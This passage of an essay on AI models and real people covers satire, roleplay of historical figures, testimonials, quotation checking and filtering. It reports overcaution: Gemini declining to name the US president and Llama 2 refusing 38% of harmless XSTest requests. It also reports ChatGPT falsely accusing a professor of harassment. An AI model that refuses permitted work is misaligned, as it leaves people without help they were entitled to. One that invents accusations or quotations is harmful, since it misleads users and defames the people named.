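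A developer can forbid its model to claim to be a real person. This rule depends only on what the model is about to write, not on licences or the user's intentions. It would prevent the most obvious deception, but it would not resolve the complaint of a woman who does not want a flirtatious copy of herself to exist at all.

### Three requests

The rights compared earlier imply different defaults for a model. Under publicity rights, it should generate a person's face, voice or endorsement only with a licence. Under the integrity right, it may generate them without one, but the developer should correct or remove the result if the person objects to a distortion. Under the right against false attribution, it may invent words for real people as long as it does not present them as genuine.

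Under a licensing rule, a model would have to refuse to write a satirical speech by a serving minister unless the developer had added an exception for satire, since no minister will license mockery of himself. An objection rule would let the user have the speech, but the minister could then file a complaint against it. *Deckmyn* creates the same danger, except that a court decides the complaint rather than a company's moderators.

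A rule against false attribution works best for a request to write a satirical speech in a minister's name. The model writes the speech and labels it as satire in a heading if the jokes don't make this obvious. It declines to lay out the same words as an official transcript with a date and a press contact. A deadpan version in the minister's cloned voice is a harder case because many listeners would believe it. The model could offer the text instead, or audio in an ordinary voice.

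If Claude followed the published instruction about real public figures literally, it would probably decline to write even the plain text. OpenAI's usage policies would not necessarily prohibit it, because invented text does not use anyone's photorealistic image or voice.

Suppose a teacher wants students to question a model speaking as Hannah Arendt, who died in 1975, about social media. A licensing rule would require the teacher to get permission from her heirs, although few places would give them any right over a free lesson. The integrity right protects her books, so her heirs might object to a passage that distorted one of them, but they would have little basis for objecting to a new conversation.

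Students who chat with a simulated Hannah Arendt will know that she isn't typing, but they may still come away with false beliefs about what she thought. In January 2023, an app called Historical Figures drew criticism because its version of Heinrich Himmler expressed regret for the Holocaust. Its users knew the software was not Himmler, but they could still have wrongly concluded that he felt regret.

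A model asked to play Arendt should do so, but keep her real sentences separate from the invented ones. It could put quotation marks only around passages it has found in her books, give the source, and note when a question is about something she never wrote about. This also helps a student who copies a line into an essay to tell whether Arendt wrote it.

If a company selling a food supplement asks a model for an enthusiastic three-sentence testimonial from a named, living cardiologist, all the rights except integrity count against presenting the sentences as hers without her permission.

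A publicity licence might allow the company to use her name in advertising for five years, but the rule against false attribution would still require her approval of these particular sentences. Patients also have an interest in accurate testimonials, and since October 2024 an American federal regulation has prohibited those that misrepresent whether the person giving them used the product.

But ghostwriting is legitimate, and the cardiologist's own assistant might send the same request. A model usually cannot tell the assistant from a swindler. OpenAI's 2025 Spec has a similar example, in which a user wants to replicate a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline and offer help with the insurer instead. For the testimonial, the model could write a draft headed "for Dr [name]'s approval", with blanks for her own experience of the product. This would barely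 inconvenience an honest assistant, but a swindler would have to do the most dishonest part, inventing her experience and approval, without the model's help.

### Quotations that nobody asked the model to invent

To catch invented quotations in ordinary answers, developers need to check the model's text before the user sees it. The check is fairly simple:

1. The software finds a source, such as an interview or a speech, and keeps its text.
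2. It compares every passage in quotation marks with that text, ignoring trivial differences such as spacing.
3. It keeps the passages that match and links them to the source. For the others, it removes the quotation marks and paraphrases what the source does support, or leaves the passage out.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answered questions with a quotation as evidence. While the model wrote the quotation, the software let it choose only words that continued a passage in one of the retrieved documents, so the quotation could not differ from the source. People judged its answers to factual questions to be plausible and well supported 80% of the time. When the model declined the third of questions it was least sure about, the figure for the rest rose to 90%.

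Anthropic released a related feature in January 2025. Claude points to passages in documents the user has supplied, and the software copies the words from there. One customer, the financial research company Endex, said invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% of its results to none. That figure comes from a product announcement, so it deserves some scepticism, but copying a passage is safer than having a model retype it.

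Checks like these still let some misquotations through. A match proves that the words occur in the document, not that the named person said them, and an article about a politician usually quotes her opponents too. A genuine remark can also mislead out of context, as the cigarette advertisement misled people about Umberto Veronesi. Errors in the source also pass the check. A chatbot that had retrieved the Ars Technica article before its withdrawal would have found Scott Shambaugh's invented quotations there, word for word. Accurate translated quotations fail the check because they never match the original wording.

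Paraphrase is appropriate in the many cases where a source supports the substance of a remark but the exact words are unavailable. Under *Böll*, human critics should do the same. But a paraphrase needs a source as much as a quotation does, because removing the quotation marks from an invented remark still leaves an invented opinion. For example, "the economist expects rates to stay high" is false if she has never discussed rates.

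When there is no source, the model should say that it cannot find a quotation. Developers have had to train models to do this, because a guess is sometimes right and most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) compares two OpenAI models on short factual questions. The older model almost never declined to answer, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one declined 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It made about two-thirds fewer errors, and its share of correct answers was only two percentage points lower. The questions asked for facts, not quotations, and both models are now old, but the trade seems very good for people who would otherwise be misquoted.

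Sometimes the user supplies the false quotation. If someone asks why an economist called pensions a fraud, and she never did, a compliant model may explain the remark instead of questioning it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August change to the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

Correcting outputs after a complaint is the last resort, and companies have sometimes done it crudely. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Filtering a name blocks true statements as well as false ones, and it affects other people with the same name.

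A narrower filter would record the disputed sentence and its close variants, and stop the model from attributing them to that person without a source. The developer would then need a way to deal with politicians who deny things they really said. The *Eppler* judgment offers a sensible rule that whoever repeats the quotation must specify when and where the person said it. The software would keep the quotation if it could link to a recording or a reliable transcript, and remove it otherwise.

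### The cost of refusing

Generating nothing about real people would be the safest legal policy for a company, but biographers, teachers, journalists and satirists would lose a useful tool. OpenAI's 2025 Spec treats some refusals as errors. A model that refuses to give a user the mayor of Toronto's office phone number has failed, just as it would have failed by giving out her private one. When OpenAI revised the document in February 2025, it argued in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that people should be able to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". The company benefits commercially from that principle, but it is right that refusals also harm people, who seldom complain because they never see what they would have received.

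Broad rules also produce silly results. In March 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch found that Google's Gemini, which Google had restricted on political subjects, sometimes declined to name the sitting president of the United States. Röttger and colleagues (2023) measured the general tendency to refuse harmless requests with XSTest, a set of 250 such requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Newer models do much better, but the test shows how easily a model trained to refuse harmful requests can start refusing harmless ones. A model trained not to invent speeches by ministers might well become reluctant to summarise their real ones.

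Refusals also push people towards other tools. If a commercial chatbot refuses a satirist's request, the satirist can use an open model on a home computer, where nobody adds a watermark or handles complaints. The minister may then be worse off than if the chatbot had written the speech and put "satire" at the top.
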